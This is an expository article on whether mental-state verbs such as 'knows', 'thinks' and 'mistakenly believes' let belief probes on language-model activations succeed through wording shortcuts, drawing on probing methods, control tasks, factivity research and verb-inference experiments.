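# Mental-state verbs as lexical cues for probes of true and false belief

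## What a belief probe measures and how a verb can mislead it

A belief probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether a character in a text believes something, or whether that belief is false. Researchers train such probes to find out whether language models track what different people believe, which is one part of what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. The probes are easy to train, but their results are hard to interpret because the wording of a text often reveals the answer. In "Anna mistakenly believes the book is in the box", the word "mistakenly" shows that the belief is false. A classifier that detects only that word will do as well on the sentence as one that uses information about where Anna was when someone moved the book.

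### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the last token of a passage can reflect everything before it. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) therefore recorded activations at the final token when they probed the model Mistral-7B-Instruct for the beliefs of story characters, and they fitted a separate probe to each attention head.

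Their probe is a logistic regression, the usual choice in this work. Write x for the list of activations. The probe computes

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. The function σ maps any number into the range between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the label is "true". Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the examples labelled true and low for the rest, without changing the language model. Since p exceeds one half exactly when w · x + b is positive, the probe's decision boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations, perpendicular to w. A successful probe shows that the information is linearly decodable, but a failed one is less conclusive because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, the information may be present in a form that a linear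 probe cannot recover.

Researchers judge a probe by its held-out accuracy, the share of labelled examples set aside before training that it classifies correctly. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks how to interpret a score such as 87.8%, which can't be called high or low without a comparison. Even a score that beats every comparison shows only that the activations correlate with the label, since the probe is trained separately from the language model, which may never use the information the probe finds. Verbs affect which comparison to choose, but the label must be defined first because "the character's belief" can mean several things.

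### One story, three labels

Psychologists test for theory of mind with the false-belief task. They tell a story in which something changes, with or without a character seeing it, and then ask what the character now thinks. In the version that Zhu and colleagues took from the BigToM benchmark, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The story ends either with Noor seeing the swap or with the sentence "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk." In the second case, she should still think that the pitcher contains oat milk.

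Zhu and colleagues followed each version with a statement about the pitcher, making four items, and gave each item two labels. The protagonist label indicates whether the statement is true according to Noor. The reality label, which they call the oracle label, indicates whether it is true in the story. A third label, the mismatch label, is "yes" when the first two differ.

| End of the story | Statement | Protagonist label | Reality label | Mismatch label |
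|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | true | true | no |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | false | false | no |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | false | true | yes |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | true | false | yes |

These labels differ in how easily a classifier can predict them with a shortcut. The mismatch label depends only on how the story ends, so a classifier that checks for the words "does not" gets all four rows right without any information about milk. The reality label depends only on the statement, since the pitcher contains almond milk either way. The protagonist label depends on both the ending and the statement. It equals the reality label when Noor sees the swap and the opposite of the reality label when she does not, a pattern called exclusive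 or.

A linear probe cannot fit that pattern if the activations carry only the reality label and the presence of "does not", as two separate numbers, because no flat boundary gets more than three of the four rows right. So if a linear probe predicts the protagonist label almost perfectly on a balanced set of such items, the language model must have already combined the two facts in the activations the probe reads, though the probe's accuracy doesn't show how.

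Many probing texts contain no story, only a report such as "Anna thinks the book is in the box". The clause after the verb, "the book is in the box", is the complement. In a plain report like this, the protagonist label of the complement is always "true", because the sentence is about what Anna thinks. The mismatch label therefore depends only on whether the complement is false, so a "false belief" probe trained on such sentences doesn't have to track perspective. It can rely on a sign that the complement is false, which the verb often provides.

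A factive verb presupposes that its complement is true, even under negation, so "Anna knows the book is in the box" and "Anna doesn't know the book is in the box" both presuppose that the book is there. A non-factive verb leaves the truth of its complement open, as in "Anna thinks the book is in the box", although choosing "thinks" where "knows" was available weakly hints at doubt. A verb or context is veridical if it entails that the complement is true, as in "Anna is right that the book is in the box". "Mistakenly believes" entails that the complement is false. The verb by itself therefore carries information about the label.

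### Three hypotheses

A high score on Noor's story or Anna's sentence is compatible with at least three accounts of what the probe has found.

On the word hypothesis, the probe detects a single word, such as "mistakenly", "knows" or "not". On the flip hypothesis, the activations encode a judgement of what is true in the story, and the model reverses that judgement whenever a cue such as "does not see" is present. On the perception hypothesis, the activations track what the character has perceived, regardless of the wording. Only the perception hypothesis comes close to what people ordinarily mean by tracking someone's belief.

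Noor's four items can distinguish the word hypothesis from the other two if the researcher uses the protagonist label. A detector for "not" scores 100% on the mismatch label but only 50% on the protagonist label, while a flip rule and a probe that follows perception both score 100% on both. Distinguishing the flip rule from the perception probe requires different wording. In one invented ending, Noor stands with her back to the counter throughout the swap. Because the text doesn't contain "does not see", the flip rule leaves the judgement about reality unchanged and wrongly predicts that Noor believes the pitcher holds almond milk. In another, Noor does not see a customer leave but watches her coworker swap the milk. The cue is now present but unrelated to the pitcher, so the flip rule wrongly assigns Noor a false belief. A probe that follows perception gets both endings right.

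These two hypotheses are harder to separate than the examples make them look. A flip rule could use a long list of cues, such as "back to the counter", "asleep" and "out of the room", and the longer the list, the harder the rule is to distinguish from a grasp of who perceived what. An experiment can rule out a flip rule that depends on a stated list of cues, but not every such rule at once.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) illustrates the general problem with a robot. Animals and children pass the "mirror test" if they see a red dot on their reflection and reach for their own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show whether it recognizes itself. The paper's argument concerns the behaviour of language models, but it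 also applies to probes, where the equivalent of the engineer's rule is a weight vector aligned with the model's representation of the word "mistakenly".

### A thousand invented sentences

Suppose there are 1,000 belief reports, each with a mismatch label that marks whether the belief is false. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate how well the verb alone can predict that label.

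| Wording | Sentences | False beliefs | Best guess from the wording | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mistakenly believes" | 200 | 200 | false | 200 |
| "thinks" | 400 | 240 | false | 240 |
| "knows" | 400 | 0 | not false | 400 |
| All | 1,000 | 440 | | 840 |

Someone who always guesses "not false" is right 560 times out of 1,000, or 56%. A verb-only baseline, a classifier that is given only the verb and related wording, is right 840 times, or 84%, without any information about who saw what or what the belief is about. The same baseline scores 50% on a test set in which every sentence contains "thinks" and half the beliefs are false. It learned that "thinks" goes with false beliefs more often than not, so it labels every belief false.

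A probe that scores 84% on these sentences does no better than the verb-only baseline, so its score is not evidence that the model represents false belief. A researcher who compares it only with the 56% may well conclude otherwise. A score of 90% would be stronger evidence than the six-point gain suggests. The verb settles 600 of the sentences, so if the probe gets all of those right, it must also get 300 of the 400 "thinks" sentences right, which is 75% compared with 60% for the verb-only baseline. Only those 400 sentences provide evidence about belief, and the overall score understates the probe's gain on them because it averages in the other 600.

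Testing on held-out sentences does not reveal whether a probe relies on the verb. Suppose the researcher sets aside 200 of the 1,000 sentences at random. About 40 will contain "mistakenly believes", 80 "thinks" and 80 "knows", with false beliefs in roughly the same proportions as before, so the verb-only baseline will again score about 84%. A held-out set exposes a probe that has memorized particular sentences, but not one that has learned the link between verb and label, because that link recurs across all the sentences that the same author or template produced.

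Stricter splits help only if they break that link. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed models for features such as whether a person in a story foresaw an outcome. For their template-based stories, they trained on seven types of scenario and tested on the eighth, holding out each type in turn, because shared plots and templates inflate accuracy. This is better than a random split. But if every type of scenario used "knows", "thinks" and "mistakenly believes" in the proportions above, the verb-only baseline would still get 84% on the held-out type.

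The problem also affects probes for things other than belief. In *Excess Separability*, a single-author preprint on detecting whether a model saw a benchmark during training, Braun (2026) observes that a probe trained to separate two sets of texts will use anything that separates them. Braun cites earlier work on such detection in which "blind" classifiers, which had no access to the model, scored highly because the two sets came from different periods and differed in topic and style. The verb-only baseline is the same kind of classifier, restricted to the few words most likely to reveal a belief label.

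### What control tasks can and cannot rule out

The best-known safeguard for probes is the control task, in which a researcher trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and measures its accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to address the concern that a probe might learn the task itself and rely little on the activations. They studied part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every context. A probe can get these tags right only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

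Their linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored about the same on the real tags, 97.3%, but 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, since the network could have memorized nearly any labels. This is one reason to use linear probes for beliefs. However, even a linear probe can pick out individual words from the activations and attach labels to them, as its 71.2% on the random tags shows.

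Belinkov notes that this design suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend it to whole sentences. Researchers who probe for beliefs have mostly used a simpler method, shuffling the labels across examples. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, were worried about the size of their probes, which had up to 16,385 adjustable parameters, so they retrained them on shuffled protagonist labels. Accuracy was at chance, and they took this as evidence that the belief representations are more than by-products of spurious correlations.

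The control resolves the worry about size, but it cannot support the conclusion about spurious correlations, as the invented sentences show. When the 1,000 labels are shuffled, about 44% of the beliefs under each verb count as false, so a verb-only classifier can do no better than answer "not false" every time and score 56%. Its selectivity is 84 minus 56, or 28 points, slightly more than Hewitt and Liang's linear probe achieved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the standard reading, that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property. Yet a classifier that uses only the verb also has high selectivity. Shuffling breaks the link between verb and label as well as the link between belief and label, so a fall to chance cannot show which of the two the probe was using.

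Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, ran both kinds of check on models that take images as well as text. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 47.4% and 52.0%, compared with 91.6% to 100% for probes trained on the true labels. They also ran a lexical test because some of their false-belief captions contained an extra clause about the character's ignorance, and shuffling the labels can't show whether a probe relies on that clause. When they removed the differences in captions and camera view, accuracy stayed within two points.

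A control task can test for a suspected wording shortcut if labels are shuffled only among examples that share the same wording cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this kind of control in studying models that write out their reasoning. The suspected shortcut was a step's position in the chain, since some positions went with success more often than others. One control shuffled the real labels only among steps at the same position, which kept position as informative as before and removed the information in everything else. For verbs, the labels can be shuffled separately within "mistakenly believes", "thinks" and "knows". The verb-only classifier then scores 84% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity is zero. A probe that scores higher on the real labels than on these shuffled ones has found something besides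 the verb, though it may be another wording cue, such as a hedge or a "not" elsewhere in the sentence.

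## What linguistics says mental-state verbs reveal about truth

The more mental-state verbs reveal about the truth of their complements, the higher a verb-only baseline can score. Linguists have argued about how much these verbs reveal since Kiparsky and Kiparsky (1970) divided them into factive verbs, like "know", and non-factive verbs, like "think".

### The negation test

Their test is to negate the sentence. Negation normally removes what a sentence entails. For example, "Anna put the book in the box" entails that the book ended up in the box, but "Anna didn't put the book in the box" does not. The complement of "know" projects, meaning that the speaker remains committed to it even when the verb is negated or appears in a question, after "may" or in an if-clause. The complement of "think" does not project, so "Anna doesn't think that the book is in the box" gives no reason to suppose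 that the book is there.

Even "know" doesn't always presuppose that its complement is true. *The CommitmentBank* (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) gives the example "It is not snowing, so of course Jane doesn't know that it's snowing", in which the speaker has just denied the complement. The form of the negation also affects what a sentence implies. *Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity* (Ziembicki, Wróblewska and Seweryn, 2022) contrasts "He didn't manage to open the door", which implies that he tried, with "It is not the case that he managed to open the door", which does not, because the longer form can deny the sentence's background assumption as well as its main claim.

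*Are there factive predicates?* (Degen and Tonhauser, 2022) points out that linguists define "factive" in two ways. Kiparsky and Kiparsky required only that the speaker presuppose the complement. Many later authors also require that the sentence entail the complement, so that nobody can accept the sentence and deny the complement without contradiction. "Make clear" meets only the first requirement. The question "Did Joan make clear that the groom is unreliable?" suggests that he is, but one can say without contradiction that Joan made this clear and was wrong.

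Verbs like "prove" are veridical but not factive. If Anna proved that the lock was faulty, it was faulty, but if she didn't prove it, the lock may or may not have been faulty. In simple affirmative sentences, "proved" is as good a sign of a true complement as "knows". The two differ only when the sentence is negated, questioned or made conditional.

English has no everyday verb that marks a belief as false the way "know" marks one as true. Writers usually add a word or phrase instead, as in "mistakenly believes" or "is under the illusion that". When removing these cues from a test set, deleting "mistakenly" leaves an ordinary belief report, but "knows" has to be replaced with another verb because the commitment to truth is part of its meaning.

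### Ten expressions, plain and negated

The table gives the ordinary readings of ten expressions with Anna as the subject and no surrounding story. The letter p stands for the complement, and "open" means the sentence doesn't settle the matter.

| Expression | Plain: is p true? | Plain: what Anna believes | Negated: is p true? | Negated: what Anna believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knows that p | true | p | true | usually lacks the belief that p |
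| realizes that p | true | p | usually true | usually lacks the belief that p |
| is annoyed that p | usually true | p | usually true | p |
| has proved that p | true | p | open | open |
| is right that p | true | p | false | p |
| thinks that p | open, with a hint of doubt | p | open | usually that p is false |
| says that p | open | p, if she is sincere | open | open |
| pretends that p | usually false | that p is false | open | open |
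| mistakenly believes that p | false | p | open | open |
| is under the illusion that p | false | p | usually false | lacks the belief that p |

The effect of "not" depends on the verb. Negating "knows" removes Anna's belief but leaves p true. Negating "is right" makes p false but leaves her belief in place, so "Anna isn't right that the book is in the box" describes a false belief without any word that means "false". Negating "is annoyed" changes neither her belief nor the truth of p. A verb-only baseline should therefore receive each verb together with its negation, because a classifier that adds separate scores for the verb and for "not" can miss their combined meaning.

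"Anna doesn't know that the book is in the box" reports ignorance, but not necessarily a false belief. Anna may think the book is in the drawer, or she may never have thought about it. The difference matters little in a story where the character saw the book in one of two possible locations, but it matters a good deal when the sentence stands alone. A dataset that labels the isolated sentence as a false belief trains the probe to treat "doesn't know" as a sign of being wrong.

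People usually take "Anna doesn't think that the book is in the box" to mean that she thinks it is *not* in the box, although the sentence could also describe someone with no opinion. Linguists call this neg-raising. *The lexical and grammatical sources of neg-raising inferences* (2019) reports judgements for nearly all English verbs that take clauses and attributes some of these inferences to particular verbs and others to the structure of the clause that follows. Tense also affects them. The protagonist label of the complement in such a sentence is therefore usually "false", but this label depends on how people interpret the sentence, not on its literal meaning alone.

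The same verb can imply different things in different constructions. In examples from *Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models* (2018), "Jo remembered that Bo left" and "Jo didn't remember that Bo left" both imply that Bo left. "Bo remembered to leave" also implies that he left, but "Bo didn't remember to leave" implies that he stayed. "Jo remembered Bo to have left" implies neither, with or without negation. Sometimes the inference comes almost entirely from the construction. Ziembicki and colleagues cite a speaker who says that, if not for the smell of medicines, "you'd think it was just a normal room". The speaker means that it wasn't a normal room, though "think" alone wouldn't indicate whether it was.

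### Why "thinks" suggests doubt

Linguists call the hint of doubt in "Anna thinks that the book is in the box" an anti-presupposition. Chemla (2008) explained it with the sentence "John believes that I have a sister", from which hearers conclude that the speaker has no sister. *Presuppositional implicatures* (Rouillard and Schwarz, 2018) and *Antipresuppositions in Counterfactuals* both set out his derivation of this inference. Here p stands for "the speaker has a sister" and B for "the speaker believes that".

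1. The speaker could have said "John knows that I have a sister". The two sentences differ by one word, and the alternative also presupposes p.
2. The linguist Irene Heim proposed that speakers follow a rule, "Maximize Presupposition!", which tells them to choose the sentence that presupposes more whenever its presupposition is appropriate. Since the speaker chose "believes", the hearer infers that she did not consider "knows" appropriate.
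3. For Chemla, presupposing p is appropriate if the speaker believes p and the hearer would take her word for it. Call the second condition A. The hearer can therefore infer: not B(p), or not B(A).
4. People expect others to take their word about their own siblings, so the hearer assumes B(A). That leaves not B(p), which means that the speaker does not believe she has a sister.
5. People also have a definite opinion on whether they have a sister, so either B(p) or B(not p). Given step 4, it must be B(not p). The speaker believes that she has no sister, and on this subject she is presumably right.

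Chemla contributed step 3. On the earlier account, a presupposition was appropriate only if speaker and hearer already shared it. The hearer could then infer only that the speaker didn't regard p as shared, though she could still be certain of it. In *Neg-raising believe and Maximize Presupposition*, Alxatib and Ðurović likewise distinguish the weak result, that the context does not presume p, from the stronger one, that it presumes p to be false. Only the stronger result makes "thinks" a sign of false belief, and it needs the assumptions in steps 4 and 5.

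The hint disappears when those assumptions fail. "John believes that Mary has a sister" suggests little about Mary's family, because the speaker has no special access to it. Rouillard and Schwarz support this contrast by testing how a hearer can object. After "John believes that I have a sister", a hearer can say, "Hey, wait a minute! You don't have a sister?" The same objection sounds odd when the sentence is about Mary.

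They argue that Chemla's condition cannot explain the difference, since the hearer would normally have taken the speaker's word about Mary as well. They propose requiring that the speaker be a reliable source on p, unless the hearer already believes p. When they change the first sentence so that the speaker is an orphan who has only heard that her adoption papers mention a sister, the hint disappears. The evidence is the two linguists' own judgements about a handful of sentences, and they call some of those judgements subtle.

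A speaker with no special access can still convey doubt. If someone announces that Mary is pregnant and the speaker replies, "John believes that Mary is pregnant", the reply sounds sceptical because the speaker could have said "knows" but avoided it. In the first person, the inference is instead about the speaker's reliability. "I believe that Mary is pregnant" leaves no doubt about what the speaker believes, so the hearer concludes that the speaker isn't a reliable source on whether Mary is pregnant, and "I believe" serves as a hedge.

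In the short stories used in belief tests, the narrator normally knows where everything is. The assumptions in steps 4 and 5 therefore hold, and a bare "Anna thinks the book is in the box" should suggest fairly strongly that it is not. If the story has already established that the book *is* in the box, the rule calls for "knows", and "thinks" sounds slightly off, as "believes" does in "Mary believes that 2+2=4". A writer who chooses the natural verb will tend to write "knows" for true beliefs and "thinks" for false ones. This could produce a dataset like the invented one above, in which 60% of the "thinks" sentences reported false beliefs. Testing whether language models are biased toward falsehood after "thinks" requires separate experiments that change only the verb.

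### How sharp the factive class is

The experiments suggest that factive verbs do not form a sharply bounded class, so a researcher who keeps a list of them out of the test set cannot assume that the remaining verbs carry no information about truth.

White and Rawlins (2018) collected judgements that come close to a human version of the verb-only baseline. For their MegaVeridicality dataset, participants answered questions such as "If somebody didn't know that a particular thing happened, did that thing happen?" with "yes", "maybe or maybe not" or "no". The complement has almost no content, so the answers depend on the verb and the grammar. Degen and Tonhauser plotted the average ratings for 517 verbs and similar expressions, each with 29 to 60 judgements, and found no gap between the expressions that linguists call factive and the rest. "Confess", "admit" and "hear", which linguists usually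 don't class as factive, projected at least as strongly as some standard factive expressions.

For the CommitmentBank, de Marneffe and colleagues collected 1,200 passages from the *Wall Street Journal*, fiction and recorded conversations. The last sentence of each contains a verb with a complement, and the verb is negated, in a question, after a modal such as "may", or in an if-clause. At least eight native speakers rated each passage for how certain its speaker was of the complement, from −3 (certain that it is false) to +3 (certain that it is true). The analysis covered 982 passages and 45 verbs.

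Factive verbs received higher ratings on the whole, but their ratings overlapped with those of non-factive verbs. The researchers measured how well different features of the sentence predicted the ratings, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The verb's factivity scored 0.126, barely more than the person of its subject (first, second or third), which scored 0.124. The specific verb used scored 0.228, which still left most of the variation unexplained.

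Ratings for "know" alone covered most of the scale. Every rater gave +3 when the listener was asked whether they knew that wasps lay their eggs in ladybirds. "How do you know the baby was born here?" averaged −0.25, since the speaker is challenging the claim. All eight raters gave −2 when a speaker said "I don't know that you could require everyone" to do something for a year or two, where "I don't know that" means "I doubt that".

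In *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) compared clauses that follow verbs to other kinds of presupposition. They wrote negated versions of natural sentences and asked five people per item how likely the presupposed content was to be true. When negated, 62.7% of the items with clause-taking verbs lost their "entailed" label, compared with 2.4% of those with time clauses such as "before being swept by the Atlanta Braves". The first figure overstates how often negation removes the inference from factive verbs, because the set included "think" and "say", whose complements are not expected to stay implied under negation.

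Degen and Tonhauser's experiments tested the idea of a factive class most directly. They combined 20 expressions with 20 complements to form questions such as "Did Sandra discover that Julian dances salsa?" Participants imagined overhearing the question at a party and moved a slider from "no" (0) to "yes" (1) to show whether the speaker was certain that Julian dances salsa. In the ratings of 266 people, the complements of all 20 expressions projected more than the content of a plain question did. The five standard factives were "know", "see", "discover", "reveal" and "be annoyed". But "acknowledge", "hear" and "inform", which linguists treat as only sometimes factive, scored at least as high as "reveal" or "discover". The averages were 0.78 for "discover" and 0.81 for "see", so a cut-off at 0.80 would split the standard factives, and there is no principled reason to put it anywhere else.

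Degen and Tonhauser repeated the experiment with 436 participants, replacing the slider, which may have encouraged graded answers, with a forced choice between "yes" and "no". The resulting ranking of the expressions was almost identical to the original (a rank correlation of 0.983, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The stricter definition, which also requires entailment, does not produce a clean class either. Degen and Tonhauser told participants to take a statement such as "Melissa knows that Danny ate the last cupcake" as true and asked whether it followed that Danny ate it. When participants answered on a slider, only "prove" and "be right" matched control sentences with an undisputed entailment, and both are among the expressions whose complements project least. With yes-or-no answers, "know", "see", "discover" and "confirm" also matched the controls, but "reveal" and "be annoyed" still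 did not. These results deserve less weight than those on projection, because Degen and Tonhauser inferred entailment from failing to find a difference from the controls, and they excluded 225 of the 600 participants in the yes-or-no version.

Speakers sometimes use "know" for beliefs that turned out to be false. A survivor of a plane crash might say "I knew I was going to die". Degen and Tonhauser discuss an example in which "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers" is followed by the discovery that bacteria cause them. One explanation in the literature is that such sentences take the viewpoint of the people involved, to whom the matter seemed certain, and that "know" has no second, non-factive meaning. Whether or not this explanation is correct, a classifier that treats every "knew" as a sign of truth will misclassify these sentences.

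Not everyone accepts that factivity comes in degrees. Ziembicki and colleagues, whose linguists annotated 2,432 Polish examples, treat it as a part of a verb's meaning that is either present or absent. This view can be consistent with the experiments. The course notes *An important distinction* distinguish whether factive verbs form a class from whether the individual inference is graded. An average of 0.78 could mean that everyone is fairly sure, or that about four in five people draw the inference outright and the rest don't draw it at all. The averages show that verbs can't easily be sorted by how strongly their complements project, but they aren't enough to tell which of these two explanations is right.

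A verb-only baseline doesn't depend on settling the dispute, because it only requires that verbs predict truth to some degree. Its input should be the verb itself rather than a factive or non-factive tag, because in the CommitmentBank the tag captured only about half as much of the variation as the verb. The input should also include the person of the subject, which was as informative as the tag.

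### Evidence or shortcut

Calling a probe's use of a verb a shortcut may be unfair. In "Anna mistakenly believes the book is in the box", the word "mistakenly" means that her belief is false, rather than merely tending to accompany false beliefs. A reader who ignored the word would misunderstand the sentence, so a probe that responds to it is making no error.

This objection is correct for explicit reports. If the question is whether a model's activations encode what a report conveys about someone's belief, a probe can legitimately use information from the verb, since a human reader would have no other evidence. But understanding a report takes more than detecting a word. "Anna mistakenly left the door open and believes the book is in the box" contains both "mistakenly" and "believes" but reports no false belief. In "Ben thinks that Anna knows the book is in the box", the word "knows" shows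 what Ben takes for granted, and the book may be somewhere else. A probe should classify both sentences correctly if it has found the meaning of the report, but not if it only detects single words.

The objection fails when the language model must infer the belief from events. Noor's story doesn't state that she is mistaken. From what she poured and what she did not see, the model has to work out that she still believes the pitcher contains oat milk. A probe can score perfectly on belief reports without the model making such an inference, because the reports state the conclusion. A perfect score therefore supports the claim that the model reads belief reports, but not the claim that the probe detects false beliefs in general.

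In an isolated report, the anti-presupposition of "thinks" is legitimate but weak evidence that the complement is false. A competent reader disregards it if the story has already shown that the book is in the box. A probe that still labels Anna's belief false because of "thinks" is wrongly using the verb as a shortcut, even though linguistic theory explains why "thinks" is associated with false belief.

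### Why "knows" cannot be paired with a false complement

The standard way to separate the effect of a verb from the effect of truth is to cross the two. A researcher would write every story once with "knows" and once with "thinks", and make the complement true in half of each set. "Thinks" fits all of these stories, but "knows" fits only those with a true complement, because "The book is in the drawer. Anna knows that it is in the box" is contradictory on its normal reading. Balancing the stories therefore cannot remove the link between "knows" and truth.

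Readers can sometimes make sense of the contradictory version. Degen and Tonhauser asked 263 people how contradictory they found sentences such as "Melissa knows that Danny ate the last cupcake, but he didn't". Participants rated these much less contradictory than outright contradictions such as "Madison laughed loudly and she didn't laugh". Some may have understood "knows" as "is sure", as in the sentence about ulcers. The experiment would still be flawed, because "knows" would then have one meaning with true complements and another with false ones.

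Negating "know" doesn't provide examples of false belief either. "Anna doesn't know that the book is in the box" can be acceptable when the book is elsewhere, as the example about snow shows, but the sentence doesn't attribute the false belief to Anna. Emotive predicates come closer. Degen and Tonhauser cite a sentence about a woman who, under the illusion that it was Sunday, was glad that she could stay in bed. Here "glad" has a false complement, but readers can already tell from "illusion" that she is mistaken.

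One option is to use only "thinks" and vary whether the complement is true. The other is to replace "knows that" with an expression that doesn't commit the narrator to a particular location. "Anna knows where the book is" names no place, so the story can't contradict the embedded clause. The sentence is true if Anna watched someone move the book and false if she didn't. Embedded questions also carry presuppositions, and Parrish and colleagues found that 82.1% of their items of this type kept the same label under negation. Here the presupposition is only that the book is somewhere, which is true in both versions of the story. But "knows where" only separates people who know the location from people who don't, so it can't distinguish someone with a false belief about the location from someone with no belief about it.

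"Looks for" avoids mental-state clauses. "Anna looks for the book in the box" can be true whether the book is in the box or in the drawer, and where she looks indicates where she thinks it is. This inference holds only if she wants to find the book and acts on her belief. If a probe fails on such sentences, it may have missed her belief, or the language model may have failed to connect the belief with the action.

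## Inference experiments on verbs and the truth of their complements

In the previous section, people rated whether the truth of the complement follows from the sentence. From about 2018, researchers began asking language models much the same question. Newer systems have replaced most of the models they tested, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The designs are still useful because they can distinguish a model that responds to the verb alone from one that works out what the whole sentence means.

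Most of these experiments use natural language inference (NLI). A model receives a premise and a hypothesis, and answers "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, or "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. To test a verb, the researcher uses a sentence containing it as the premise and the verb's complement as the hypothesis. "The book was in the box" follows from "Anna realized that the book was in the box", but not from "Anna hoped that the book was in the box". When the premise is negated, the complement still follows with factive verbs, such as "realize", but not with verbs that are only veridical, such as "prove".

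These questions are about the book, not Anna's mind, but the mismatch label of a plain belief report depends on the same fact. So a model that answers them well has already computed most of what a false-belief probe must predict.

### How people judge the complements

Ross and Pavlick (2019) built the test in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?* from MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset that draws on several genres. They selected at most 40 sentences per verb in which the verb introduces a clause with "to" or "that", leaving out any that contained a negation, an "if" or a passive construction. They made two premise-hypothesis pairs from each sentence. For "He knows that the answer is 5", the hypothesis in both pairs was "The answer is 5", and the premise was the original sentence in one pair and its negation in the other.

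Three crowdworkers rated each pair from −2 (the hypothesis is definitely not true) to 2 (definitely true). Ross and Pavlick dropped a sentence if any rater said either of its pairs made no sense, and dropped a verb if fewer than four of its sentences remained. That left 1,498 sentences (2,996 pairs) and 137 verbs, counting "hope to" and "hope that" separately.

Linguists predict the ratings from a verb's "signature", which is what the verb implies about its complement in a plain sentence and in a negated one. "Know that" implies that its complement is true in both, "manage to" implies that it is true in the plain sentence and false in the negated one, and "hope to" leaves it open in both. When averaged over sentences, the ratings for each verb mostly matched its signature. "David Plotz failed to change my mind" scored −2.0 for the claim that he changed it, and the negated version scored 1.67.

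The signature predicted ratings of individual sentences poorly, explaining about 11% of the variation, while the specific verb explained about 72%. A regression with 137 categories would explain at most about 9% of pure noise in a dataset of this size, so most of the verb's advantage is real. In the CommitmentBank, the verb also explained more than the signature but left most of the variation unexplained. The verb probably explained more in Ross and Pavlick's data because their raters saw each sentence without the surrounding passage, and because their verbs included "refuse to" and "fail to", which strongly suggest that the complement is false. If so, a verb-only baseline should do better on isolated belief reports than on reports embedded in a longer text.

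Ratings still varied between sentences with the same verb. "Everyone knows that the CPI is the most accurate" scored 1.7 with or without "not". "I know that I was born to succeed" scored 0.7, and 0.3 when negated.

Ross and Pavlick also found what they call a veridicality bias. Raters tended to treat verbs that should not imply whether their complement is true, such as "think that" and "want to", like "manage to". They leaned towards judging the complement true in plain sentences and false in negated ones. Raters concluded from "The GAO has indicated that it is unwilling to compromise" that it was unwilling (1.7). When the GAO "has not indicated" this, they leaned towards judging the complement false (−1.0).

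This bias is the opposite of the hint of doubt that linguists attribute to "thinks". Both can be right, because the hint depends on a well-informed speaker, such as the narrator of a story. Writers of news reports and travel guides often have no better access to the facts than the people they quote, so a reader may reasonably treat what those people think or indicate as evidence. Whether "thinks" suggests a true or false complement therefore depends on the kind of text. Researchers have to measure this in the probe's training texts rather than rely on linguistic theory.

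The response format also affects the size of the bias. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui, 2021) used a five-point scale and counted a score of 4 or 5 as "entailment". Raters often accepted that a man was jumping a wall because someone "believed that a man is jumping off a low wall". When the verb was non-veridical and the hypothesis followed from its complement, they gave the textbook answer, no entailment, only 44.9% of the time. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2023) had people label each pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. After verbs such as "hope" and "think", the majority label was "neutral" for 99% to 100% of the pairs. People can express "probably true" on a scale, but when they must choose among three labels, they apparently treat it as neutral.

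Researchers disagree about which answer a model should give. For Ross and Pavlick, a good model reproduces human ratings, including the bias. Ziembicki and colleagues used no scale and trained their models to predict the semantic relation that their linguists had annotated, whether or not ordinary readers would agree. A model that answers "true" after "thinks" can therefore meet Ross and Pavlick's standard but be wrong according to the linguists' annotations.

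### Whether models respond to the verb

Ross and Pavlick tested BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. They removed from MultiNLI the pairs they had used to build their test, fine-tuned BERT on the rest, and compared its answers with the human ratings, which they had sorted into the same three categories.

| Verbs | Sentences | Agreement, plain | Agreement, negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factive ("know that", "realize that") | 212 | 62% | 29% |
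| "manage to", "begin to" and similar | 100 | 57% | 73% |
| "forget to", "fail to" | 25 | 80% | 52% |
| "refuse to", "decline to" and similar | 55 | 93% | 2% |
| No predicted inference ("try to", "hope to") | 935 | 21% | 44% |
| All 137 verbs | 1,498 | 34% | 44% |

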